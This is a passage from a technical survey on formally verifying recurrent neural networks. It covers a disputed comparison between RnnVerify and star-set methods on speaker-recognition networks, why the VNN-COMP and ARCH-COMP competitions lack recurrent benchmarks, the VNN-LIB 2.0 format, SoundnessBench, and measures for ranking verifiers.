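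RnnVerify may also have a bug. Its method is sound on paper, but the program could still contain a mistake, for example in how it translates a network into queries. However, RNSVerify, an exact tool from another group, also proved every query on the small network. If RnnVerify's answers are false for the original property, so are RNSVerify's, and the most likely cause would be something both runs shared, such as the files describing the network. Tran and colleagues also reran RNSVerify but published only its running times, although its answers would have been much more useful.

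The error could also be in the star program. Tran and colleagues note that their approximate version returned "unknown" wherever the exact version found a violation. This is weak support for the exact version's results, since both versions belong to the same software and could share a mistake. A more direct check would be to run the network on one of the violating input sequences and see which speaker it predicts. The paper shows the range of each output over one violating star but doesn't report this check.

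Rounding errors could flip a few close decisions, but they can hardly account for the result at a disturbance of 1.

There seems to be no published reply or later rerun, and the cause is still unresolved. The latest listed version of the paper by Jacoby and colleagues dates from August 2020, almost three years before the star results appeared.

### Counting proofs and seconds

Tran and colleagues ran only the approximate star method on the six larger networks. The table compares RnnVerify with the most precise star setting, a relaxation factor of 0. Each entry gives the number of inputs proved robust, out of 25, and the average time per input.

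| Network | RnnVerify, 5 steps | Stars, 5 steps | RnnVerify, 20 steps | Stars, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N_{2,0}$ | 25 in 3.13 s | 25 in 0.02 s | 25 in 4.98 s | 23 in 0.08 s |
| $N_{2,2}$ | 25 in 16.72 s | 23 in 0.04 s | 25 in 8.31 s | 9 in 91.68 s |
| $N_{4,0}$ | 25 in 13.39 s | 24 in 0.01 s | 12 in 150.75 s | 25 in 0.13 s |
| $N_{4,2}$ | 19 in 32.93 s | 22 in 0.08 s | 15 in 14.07 s | 18 in 14.28 s |
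| $N_{4,4}$ | 25 in 6.05 s | 25 in 0.07 s | 8 in 2.61 s | 21 in 509.02 s |
| $N_{8,0}$ | 2 in 2.54 s | 22 in 0.10 s | 2 in 14.37 s | 17 in 10.60 s |

Over all 2,850 queries, the paper gives 2,191 proofs for RnnVerify and 2,463 for its own star method, an improvement of about 12%. The RnnVerify total seems to be a mistake. Its individual results add up to only 1,918 (counting $N_{2,2}$ as 25 at every horizon, as in the original paper), which is one less than Jacoby and colleagues reported. With that total, the star method would lead by 28%. The fastest star setting, which the paper puts almost 10% behind RnnVerify, would be slightly ahead with 1,978 proofs.

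The bigger problem is that these totals count false proofs as well as true ones, so a program that always answered "proved" would get a perfect score on all 2,850 queries in almost no time. On $N_{2,2}$ at 20 steps, RnnVerify reported 25 proofs and the star method 9. If RnnVerify is sound, it is far better on this network, because it proved robustness for at least 16 inputs that the star method could not. But if about half of the inputs have violations, as the exact analysis found for the small network at 20 steps, then about half of RnnVerify's proofs are false and the star method did better.

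We can't correct the score by subtracting the false proofs, because nobody knows which ones they are. Tran and colleagues used exact stars only on the small network, so for the larger ones we don't know which of the approximate method's "unknown" results correspond to real violations. The comparison is also slightly unfair to stars, because they prove that no other speaker can overtake the first, which is a stronger result than proving it only for the runner-up.

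Running times have a similar weakness. The speed-up given in the abstract is 100 to 5,000 times for the approximate method. At five steps, the most precise setting was between 24 and about 900 times as fast as RnnVerify. At 20 steps, it was still over a thousand times as fast on $N_{4,0}$, but had no advantage on $N_{4,2}$ and was much slower on $N_{2,2}$ and $N_{4,4}$.

The gap is largest on $N_{4,4}$, where stars averaged 509 seconds and RnnVerify 2.6. This is partly because RnnVerify often fails quickly on this network. Between six and seven steps, its proofs fell from 25 to 8 and its average time from 2.1 to 0.9 seconds. The average covers all 25 inputs, so quick failures lower it. Dividing the total time by the number of proofs gives about 8 seconds per proof for RnnVerify and 606 for stars, which makes stars about 74 times slower instead of 195.

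Tran and colleagues also varied the size of the disturbance, up to about 0.06, on $N_{8,0}$, the network where RnnVerify had already done worst. They found that relaxed stars clearly outperformed RnnVerify in both number of proofs and running time.

### Inputs that never change

All these results concern small variations around a random vector that repeats at every step. Such an input has no correct speaker, and Jacoby and colleagues treat the network's answer to the undisturbed input as correct. This is a reasonable definition of robustness, but it leaves open how the network treats speech. Twenty steps is also short, since Jacoby and colleagues write that real applications can involve hundreds.

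A constant input also tests only part of a network's memory. If the two-unit network from the earlier examples receives 1 at every step, it goes through (1,0) and (3,1) to (5,3) and then stays there. If it receives −1 at every step, it alternates between (0,1) and (0,0), much as inputs 14 and 15 alternate between robust and not robust. But if it receives 1 and then −1, it is in state (1,3) at step 2. No constant input would lead to this state, even with the benchmark's small disturbances, so a test with constant inputs would miss any fault that appears only there.

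Real speech rises and falls, so memory units would probably cross zero more often. That would make more ReLUs unstable, so the star results could be considerably worse on recordings.

RnnVerify might do even worse. Its snapshot network has a single range per input for all steps. Jacoby and colleagues can also let this range change linearly with time, and describe how to encode more complicated cases with extra neurons. For a recording with a different vector at every step, the simple choice would be a range wide enough to contain the whole recording, far wider than 0.01 on either side. Star sets and RNSVerify avoid this problem because they accept a separate input set for each step. Constant inputs are therefore the easiest case for RnnVerify, the tool that came with the benchmark.

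The benchmark is still useful. A false proof is an error even when it concerns a random constant input, and tests on the small network revealed a conflict that separate experiments would have hidden. But a ranking of verifiers on these queries may not hold for networks that process human speech.

### Who compared with whom

Most papers on recurrent verifiers don't compare tools on the same networks. For each paper that does, the table lists the networks and the other tools it ran on them.

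| Work | Networks | Steps | Property | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues (RNSVerify) | pendulum agent, 16 units | 1–8 | limit on the angle | none, only its own two unrollings |
| Ko and colleagues (POPQORN) | LSTMs for MNIST | 4–14 | certified radius | an attack, no other verifier |
| Jacoby and colleagues (RnnVerify) | small speaker-recognition network | 2–20, once 180 | runner-up stays behind | RNSVerify |
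| Zhang, Shinn and colleagues | decision network, 7 units | 110 | correct choice | NNV, Spacer |
| Ryou and colleagues (PROVER) | LSTM for MNIST, 32 units | 7 | certified radius for one frame | POPQORN |
| Mohammadinejad and colleagues (DiffRNN) | original and compressed networks for MNIST and activities | 3–14 | limit on the difference between outputs | POPQORN |
| Tran and colleagues (star sets) | seven speaker-recognition networks | 2–20 | answer stays the same | RnnVerify, RNSVerify |
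| Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (DeepAgn) | networks for MNIST | 7 | safe radius | POPQORN, an attack |
| Lin and Hong | plain networks for CIFAR10 and MNIST strokes | 8–45 | local robustness | POPQORN's bounds |
| Marzari and Marchesini (RNN-ProVe) | GRU agents | any feasible history | share of dangerous memories | POPQORN's bounds, plain sampling |
| Zhang and Xu | two carts, 12 units | 5 | avoiding an unsafe region | none |

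POPQORN is the tool most often compared against, in five of the eleven rows. But each paper tested it on a different problem, so the results can't be combined to rank the other tools. For example, PROVER certified larger radii than POPQORN, and DiffRNN proved more output differences than POPQORN, but these results don't show how PROVER and DiffRNN compare with each other.

A shared data set is not enough to make experiments comparable, because a benchmark instance also fixes the trained network, the input set and the property. Four of the five papers that ran POPQORN used MNIST, as did Ko and colleagues before them, but one paper measures radii while another counts how many failed samples it can recover by splitting units.

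Jacoby and colleagues described POPQORN as a technique for one kind of property, robustness. Robustness is the only property in their benchmark, yet neither they nor Tran and colleagues ran POPQORN on that benchmark. So there are no linear-bound results on these networks to compare with those for invariants and stars, or to check the disputed answers against.

Later work on star sets has moved to other networks. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) is inspired by the star method of Tran and colleagues but applies it to LSTMs. RnnVerify could not have been run on those networks, because Jacoby and colleagues left LSTMs to future work.

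In the table, only Tran and colleagues reused both the networks and the inputs of an earlier paper. But they describe a different property from the one in that paper, so it is uncertain whether any two papers in the table address exactly the same problem.

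## Do the verification competitions cover recurrent networks?

Tran and colleagues ran both tools in the speaker-recognition dispute themselves, and one of the tools was their own. In a competition, the organisers can run every tool on the same files under the same rules. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020 and introduced standard file formats and hardware in 2021, but its 2025 edition had no benchmark with a recurrent network. ARCH-COMP's category for neural networks in closed loops had no such benchmark in 2025 or 2026.

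### What a competition fixes

An instance in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Every network comes in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks. Every property comes in VNN-LIB, a language for constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. The organisers rent computers of equal cost, and each team chooses between more processor cores and a graphics processor. Eight teams entered in 2025, one withdrew, and the other seven competed on 16 benchmarks in the regular track and nine in the extended track.

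A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so the property holds if no input fits the description. A shared file would have made clear which property the speaker-recognition tools had to check. It would contain one comparison between two outputs if they only had to check whether the runner-up could match the top speaker's score, and 19 comparisons joined by "or" if they had to check every other speaker.

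A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the tool is right more than 93.75% of the time. The 2025 competition gave no bonus for speed, so a tool only had to finish within the time limit.

If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. Under these rules, if all 31 counterexamples in the speaker-recognition dispute were valid, RnnVerify would score 69 × 10 − 31 × 150 = −3,960 points on the 100 published cases, and the star method would score 1,000. If none were valid, the scores would be reversed.

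A tool still earns points for a false proof if nobody finds a counterexample, so some benchmarks contain planted counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues also found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not on another. They therefore calculated the results twice, once without a tolerance and once with one of 0.000001, and the tools in fifth and sixth place swapped positions. In a recurrent network, such rounding differences could grow from step to step.

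### Sequences without recurrence

The 2025 list includes fully connected, convolutional and residual networks as well as vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Several benchmarks involve data that arrive in order, but their networks receive all of it at once:

| Benchmark | Data that arrive in order | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL CNN | sensor readings from an aircraft component | a window of 400 to 800 numbers |
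| NN4Sys, adaptive bitrate | recent video downloads | the recent history as one long vector |
| safeNLP | the words of a sentence | 30 numbers that represent the whole sentence |

The networks in the first row estimate how long a mechanical part will last. They detect patterns across the window with convolutions, so they need no hidden state. In safeNLP, a separate language model turns each sentence into a vector, and the network to be verified has only one hidden layer.

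In one case, benchmark designers replaced a recurrent network with a feedforward one. The NN4SysBench website presents verification problems from computer systems, including a learned Bloom filter, which predicts whether a string belongs to a stored set. In the original design, a GRU with 16 memory units read the string character by character. The benchmark version is a fully connected network with two inputs. The designers don't explain this change on the website, although they say they changed three other networks because of the limits of current verifiers. The Bloom filter is not among the NN4Sys networks in VNN-COMP 2025.

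In the 2025 call for participation on the VNN-COMP website, the organisers gave separate categories for feedforward and recurrent networks as an example of how they might divide the problems. In practice, they divided the benchmarks by vote in both 2024 and 2025. In 2025, a benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participating teams voted for it, and the extended track if it got at least one vote but fell short of half.

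The 2025 list does not settle whether any of the five earlier editions included a recurrent network. The first edition was a friendly event without a ranking. SAIL (2020), the group that distributes RNSVerify, already had that verifier for recurrent networks but entered two other tools, VENUS and VeriNet. It also contributed three fully connected feedforward networks for recognising handwritten digits.

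Wooding (2026) announced similar procedures for the seventh edition in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*. New benchmarks were due in May, and the organisers planned to present the results in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July. The 2025 report came out in December, five months after the results, so a 2026 report on the same schedule would appear around the end of the year.

### Closed loops with feedforward controllers

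ARCH-COMP belongs to a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Tools in its neural-network category check controllers together with the physical systems they control. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe the category's eighth edition. Four tools took part, one fewer than in 2025, and the 12 benchmarks were unchanged.

The category's definition rules out recurrent controllers because it describes the control signal as the output of a feedforward network that receives the current state of the physical system. A controller that receives the full state also has less need for memory than one with a partial view, such as the controller of Hosseini's moon rover. Zhang and Xu's two carts would suit this category if their controller didn't have eight memory units.

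Errors can still build up over time in these benchmarks, because the controlled system carries its state forward. In one of them, a spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds and must stay below a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. Simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable sets that CORA, one of the four tools, computed grew so fast that the tool could not decide whether the spacecraft stays below the limit.

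The VerticalCAS benchmark comes closest to a network with memory. It models a system that advises a pilot how to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The system has nine possible advisories and nine feedforward networks, and the previous advisory determines which network computes the next one. The previous advisory therefore acts as a hidden state stored outside the networks. CORA does not support several controllers in one system, so its developers wrote a custom algorithm for the benchmark.

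ARCH-COMP does not aim to rank tools, and its results are harder to compare than those of VNN-COMP. CORA verified a cart that balances a pole only after its developers reduced the range of each starting value to 40% of its original width. With four starting values, this leaves about 2.6% of the volume of the original set of starting states. Another tool, immrax, assumes the controller reacts continuously, although most benchmarks specify a controller that updates at fixed intervals.

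Musau and Johnson (2018) had already proposed a recurrent benchmark at the workshop, in *Verification of Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks (Benchmark Proposal)*, for networks whose hidden state changes continuously instead of in steps. It is not among the 12 benchmarks of 2025 and 2026. Johnson is now a general chair of VNN-COMP and a co-author of the 2026 ARCH-COMP report, so at least one organiser of both competitions knows the problem well.

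### What the file formats can express

ONNX can store recurrent networks, and it can represent a whole recurrent, LSTM or GRU layer with a single operator. Qualcomm's *Supported ONNX Ops* lists the plain recurrent operator as supported by the company's software, but without custom activation functions. A verifier also has to support every operator in a network before it can analyse that network.

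The first version of VNN-LIB is more restrictive because it assumes one network with one input and one output, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. To specify a property that involves several copies of a network, users must therefore merge the copies into a single ONNX file. For a recurrent network, that means unrolling it. Roy and colleagues object to merging because the verified file is no longer the one that runs in practice, and because the verifier cannot reuse its analysis of one copy for another.

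Daggitt (2025) announced the new version in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. A file can now declare several networks and mark one as identical to another. Roy and colleagues suggest using this for properties that compare two runs of the same network, such as the property that a larger input never produces a smaller output. The same feature could also link the time steps of a recurrent network.

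Take the two-unit network from the earlier examples and the question whether it can be in state (1,1) at step 2. The first copy receives $h_0$ and $x_1$ and returns $h_1$. The second receives $h_1'$ and $x_2$ and returns $h_2$. The file then needs these constraints:

$$h_0 = (0,0), \quad -1 \le x_1 \le 1, \quad x_2 = 0, \quad h_1' = h_1, \quad h_2 = (1,1)$$

The condition $h_1' = h_1$ passes the memory from one step to the next. A verifier that supports the new version should find the solution $x_1 = 0.5$.

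Version 2.0 also allows constraints on values inside a network, such as the hidden state at step 3 of an unrolled network. To constrain that state in the first version, the author would have to make it an additional output.

The horizon still has to be fixed because each copy needs its own declaration, so a run of 100 steps would need 100 declarations. The dimensions of every input are also fixed numbers, so a single query can't cover emails of every length. The language also has no way to state that a property holds "for every step".

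However, a file can encode the check that an invariant has to pass, which is whether one step can lead out of a given set. VNN-COMP 2025 already included such a benchmark, cersyve, for feedforward networks. In it, the tools check a safety certificate for a controlled system, and one of the certificate's two conditions is that the system never leaves the set of states declared safe. A recurrent benchmark of this kind would be possible even in the first version of VNN-LIB, with the old hidden state and the new input combined into one input vector. But whoever writes the file would have to supply the invariant, so the benchmark would not test the search for one, which is RnnVerify's main task.

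The new version also lets authors specify whether a query concerns real numbers or a particular floating-point format. A verifier may ignore rounding only if the author explicitly allows it.

All this depends on how many verifiers adopt the new version. When Daggitt announced it, existing tools still needed adapting, and he planned to send students to help. The standard also defines a way for verifiers to report which kinds of query they support, which would make it easier to see which ones could enter a recurrent benchmark.

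### Why the recent lists have no recurrent benchmark

A shortage of tools is only part of the explanation. Of the seven tools ranked in 2025, three list recurrent networks as supported: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV, which came first, third and fifth. The competition did not test these claims. But an architecture can be included without wide support, since the extended track requires only one vote. The α,β-CROWN team proposed its vision transformer benchmark to encourage work on transformers, and limited the models to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify.

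The formats do not rule out fixed-horizon benchmarks either. Other proposers have worked around the limits of VNN-LIB by changing the network. For example, the LinearizeNN benchmark checks a relation between inputs and outputs, so its designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output.

The speaker-recognition networks would fit into the competition in unrolled form. Unrolled over 20 steps, the network with one recurrent layer of eight units has 320 ReLUs, 160 in its memory units and 160 in its feedforward layers. Each of the collision-avoidance networks that VNN-COMP uses has 300. The unrolled network would have 800 inputs, as many as the largest Collins RUL network. The full set of 2,850 queries would be too large, because the time limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours, which would leave 7.6 seconds per query. A selection of 180 queries would allow two minutes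 each. However, such a benchmark would mainly compare feedforward verifiers, since a tool like RnnVerify works on the recurrent network itself.

The best-supported explanation for 2025 is that nobody proposed a recurrent benchmark. Every benchmark put to the vote received at least one vote and entered one of the two tracks, so the teams did not vote down a recurrent one. Many proposals come from groups that also compete. Kaulen and colleagues describe 22 of the 25 benchmarks in detail, and 12 of those came from groups with a tool in the 2025 competition. Most of the specialised verifiers for recurrent networks, such as RnnVerify, POPQORN and PROVER, were not in that competition, so their developers had less reason to prepare a benchmark for it.

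Demand may also be low, since engineers now often use convolutional networks or transformers for sequences. But the competitions' benchmark lists are a poor measure of demand, because designers sometimes adapt their benchmarks to what verifiers can handle. *NN4SysBench* includes a separate "compatible version" of its benchmarks so that existing tools can run them. If other designers do the same, the lists could omit recurrent networks that engineers still use.

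## How can verifiers be compared when the right answer is unknown?

A shared recurrent benchmark would not by itself show which verifier to trust, because nobody knows the right answer to most hard instances. In the 2023 competition for feedforward networks, Marabou, the verifier that RnnVerify relies on, reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. No other tool could find a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addresses such cases by providing test networks with violations that are known in advance.

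### Planting a violation that attacks miss

Verifiers usually try a quick attack before they attempt a proof. A planted violation therefore tests the proof method only if the attack misses it. Zhou and colleagues start with a random input and a random label, 0 or 1. They choose a point $x'$ near a corner of the permitted region, where every number differs from the original by 98% to 100% of $\varepsilon$. Then they train the network with a loss that has two parts. The first makes the network wrong at $x'$:

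$$\max\big(0,\ f_y(x') - f_{y'}(x') + 0.01\big)$$

Here $f_y$ is the score of the correct class and $f_{y'}$ that of the wrong one. The loss is zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training has no reason to increase the lead, which would make the violation easier to find. (The printed formula takes the correct class's score at the original input instead of $x'$, which is probably a slip.)

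The second part is adversarial training. In each round, an attack searches the region for disturbances that cause errors, and the network learns to classify the disturbed inputs correctly. But learning from new disturbances tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues train on the disturbances from the last 300 rounds together.

Afterwards they run much stronger attacks and keep only the planted violations that every attack misses. This left 206 of 260 violations, spread over 26 small networks. In two networks where they measured the distance, the planted points were on average 0.0003 and 0.0007 away from correctly classified inputs, while $\varepsilon$ was 0.5 and 0.2 respectively.

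They tested four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou. The table shows every network on which at least one tool claimed to prove robustness despite a hidden violation. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, it gives the results from runs that split on activations.

| Network | Hidden violations | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
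| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolutional with tanh | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | not supported | 9 | not supported |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | not supported | 10 | not supported |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because both use a library called auto_LiRPA. It assumed that an average pooling layer moves its window by exactly the window's width, which wasn't true of these networks. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to the solver Gurobi. Marabou made no false claims about fully connected ReLU networks, the kind RnnVerify gives it, so this finding does not explain the speaker-recognition dispute.

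Agreement between two tools is weak evidence that they are correct if they share code. DiffRNN and the splitting method of Lin and Hong both start from POPQORN's bounds, so an error in those bounds could affect all three.

SoundnessBench can expose false proofs, but a tool that always returns "unknown" passes it. The SAT ReLU benchmark also includes instances with no counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark's designer translated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3SAT formulas into networks, much as in the proof that reachability is NP-hard. The right answer to each of the 100 instances follows from its formula.

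Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong result in the regular track. The counts ranged from one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 955 for Agate, a new tool with a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a recurrent network.

### A violation that appears only after several steps

A recurrent version of SoundnessBench should test whether a verifier tracks the hidden state correctly. One could disturb only the first input of a sequence and train the network to give the right answer at every step except step 8. Since the other inputs are unchanged, the disturbance can cause the error at step 8 only through the hidden state. The first part of the loss would apply at step 8, and adversarial training would cover the other disturbances and the earlier steps.

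Planting a violation in a recurrent network would be harder than planting one in a feedforward network. The same weights produce the answer at every step, so a change that makes step 8 wrong can easily make step 7 wrong too. Every attack also has to run the network for eight steps, which makes training slower. The final filter would need attacks that search over whole sequences, or a violation might count as hidden only because the attack was weak.

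A network worked out by hand needs no training. The two-unit network, with a first input between −1 and 1 and zeros afterwards, can be in state (1,1) only at step 2. That gives a unit test, a small check with a known answer that developers can run after every change to their program:

| Verifier's answer | Is (1,1) reachable at step 2? | Is (1,1) reachable at step 3? |
|---|---|---|
| "unreachable" | wrong, the verifier is unsound | correct |
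| "unknown" | sound but inconclusive | sound but too imprecise |
| "reachable" | correct if it supplies the input 0.5 | wrong, no input leads there |

Exact star sets and hybrid zonotopes exclude (1,1) at step 3, but interval arithmetic and the triangle relaxation do not. All the numbers in the test have short binary forms, so rounding cannot explain a wrong answer.

Adding memory units can delay the violation. One extra pair, which copies $p$ and $q$ one step late, is in state (1,1) only at step 3. Each further pair adds another step of delay, so with ten extra pairs, the last is in state (1,1) only at step 12. The copies never receive negative values, so they add no unstable ReLUs. This version therefore tests whether a verifier keeps the time steps separate, not whether it can handle many cases.

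The violation is easy to find in both versions. An attack that gradually reduces the distance to (1,1) will find 0.5 from any positive starting input, so a tool could answer the question about step 2 correctly without using its proof method.

### What to measure

The number of instances solved is the most common measure. This count should separate proofs from violations, because a tool can find violations by attack alone. It does not measure how close a tool came to solving the instances it failed on.

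A tool's measured running time depends on whether start-up is included. In the 2026 competition, starting a tool took between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds. The organisers measured this on tiny networks and allowed for it in the time limits. Star sets needed only 0.02 seconds for some of the speaker-recognition queries, so a comparison on those queries that included start-up would mostly measure loading time.

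Differences in hardware also make verifiers' speeds hard to compare. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) points out that a verifier on an ordinary processor (CPU) can work on one query per core, while a verifier on a graphics processor (GPU) uses the whole device for one query. Suppose a CPU tool takes 60 seconds per query on each of 64 cores, and a GPU tool takes 2 seconds per query. The GPU tool answers a single query 30 times faster, but the CPU tool finishes 64 queries in a minute and the GPU tool only 30.

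A verifier's margin gives more information than whether it proved a property. For a property written as $f(y) > 0$ for all outputs $y$, *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest value of $f$ over the over-approximated output set as the margin. A positive margin proves the property. For the claim that $p$ is below 3 at step 3 in the two-unit network, $f = 3 - p$. The exact margin is 3, the triangle relaxation gives 1, and interval arithmetic gives −1. Counting proofs would rate the exact method and the triangle relaxation equally, because both margins are positive.

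Margins can be compared only if they are for the same property and output scale, and only if the tools are sound, since an unsound tool can report a margin that is too large. Margins also don't always improve when a tool does more work. Ren and colleagues followed α,β-CROWN as it split problems from five networks into cases. On one network, the margin fell at least once along 28% of the paths from the original problem to the smallest cases.

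The natural measure for reachability itself is the size of the computed set. At step 1 of the two-unit network, interval arithmetic gives a square of area 1 and the triangle relaxation gives a triangle of area 0.5. The exact set consists of two segments with area 0, so the ratio of either area to the exact one is undefined. Volume also exaggerates differences in networks with many memory units. A box that is 10% too wide in every direction has about twice the correct volume with eight units, but about 446 times the correct volume with 64. Measuring the width of each unit's range avoids both problems but ignores relations between units.

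Recurrent networks add another measure, the largest horizon at which a tool still succeeds. It can contradict the number of proofs, as in this invented example with ten true properties at each horizon:

| Horizon (invented data) | Proved by tool A | Proved by tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 10 | 6 |
| 10 steps | 10 | 6 |
| 20 steps | 5 | 5 |
| 40 steps | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 22 |

Tool A has more proofs in total, but tool B still proves half of the properties at 40 steps, where tool A proves none. If the designers added a horizon of 80 steps and tool B proved four properties at that horizon, it would lead on both measures.

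### How the choice of instances changes the ranking

The ranking of real verifiers also depends on the instances. König and colleagues tested eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers from earlier research. The tests took 16 CPU years and one GPU year, and no tool was best throughout. They criticise earlier work for testing new methods on a few benchmarks, often made for the method being tested, and against baselines chosen for unclear reasons.

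The thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) includes a later version of the study, with five CPU tools and three GPU tools. It lists how many instances at least one tool of each kind could solve. Not all of the tools support every activation function.

| Networks | Instances | Solved by a CPU tool | Solved by a GPU tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, MNIST | 2,500 | 1,913 | 2,308 |
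| ReLU, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 972 | 2,364 |
| Tanh, MNIST | 600 | 556 | 319 |
| Tanh, CIFAR-10 | 600 | 0 | 497 |

VeriNet was the only CPU tool for tanh networks. On MNIST it solved far more instances than the GPU tools combined, but on CIFAR-10 it solved none. A benchmark that used only one of these data sets would therefore rank VeriNet either first or last.

The comparison also depends on the mix of true and false properties. For ReLU networks, the GPU tools returned 2,262 violations and 102 proofs on CIFAR-10, but 128 violations and 2,180 proofs on MNIST. A tool therefore does well on CIFAR-10 mainly by finding counterexamples and on MNIST mainly by proving robustness.

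These counts also depend on an assumption about the right answer. Verifiers sometimes contradict each other, and some don't return a counterexample to check. König treated such instances as robust, so a false proof may count as correct.

Tools that solve different instances can be useful together even if one solves more in total. König and colleagues measure a tool's value to a group by its marginal contribution, the number of instances the group would lose without it. Suppose two tools solve the same 100 instances and a third solves 20 others. The third contributes 20, but each of the first two contributes nothing because the other can replace it. The Shapley value corrects this by averaging a tool's marginal contribution over every order in which the tools could join the group, which gives 50, 50 and 20 in this example.

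Instances that are too easy raise every tool's total without distinguishing between them. Kaulen entered a deliberately simple verifier, SuperSimple, in the 2026 competition partly to detect benchmarks with many such instances. It runs an attack and then computes linear bounds, without splitting into cases. It still solved 1,551 instances in the regular track, about half the winner's 3,164. Interval arithmetic could be used to detect easy benchmarks for recurrent networks, since it was enough for most of the decision-network tests of Zhang, Shinn and colleagues.

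### Choices that matter for recurrent networks

A recurrent instance must specify whether inputs can change from step to step. If the inputs to the two-unit network can vary freely between −1 and 1, the network can reach (1,1) from step 2 on. If the input must stay constant, the network can never reach (1,1), because $p$ is always larger than $q$ for a positive constant and always 0 otherwise. A tool that assumes free inputs would therefore report a violation where one that assumes constant inputs would report a proof.

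The horizon affects how much credit a proof deserves. A single invariant could prove the property for all 19 horizons in a benchmark like the speaker-recognition one, while a tool that works step by step needs a separate result for each. A comparison can test both kinds of tool on the same fixed-horizon questions and record unbounded proofs separately. Each instance also has to specify whether the property applies only to the last step or to every step up to it.

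Finally, the right answer can depend on the arithmetic. The memory unit that stores bits computes $p_t = \tfrac12(p_{t-1} + u_t)$, starting from 0. Suppose the first bit is 0 or 1, the next 28 are 0 and the thirtieth is 1. In exact arithmetic, $p_{30}$ can exceed 0.5, because a first bit of 1 gives $0.5 + 2^{-30}$. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it cannot, because this number rounds to exactly 0.5. A verifier for real numbers and a verifier for the program as it runs would therefore give different answers, and both would be right.

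Competitions for feedforward networks already have this problem. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues tried allowing a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, which raised the number of incorrect results for SobolBox, a sampling-based tool, from 55 to 437. Without the tolerance, NNV received points for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples on the same benchmark of 200 instances, so the two tools must have earned points for opposite answers on at least 19 instances.

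For 2026, the organisers specified which software runs the network and required every counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but cannot refute another tool's proof. In the 30-step example, a tool that reported a first bit of 1 as a counterexample and a tool that reported a proof could therefore both receive full points.
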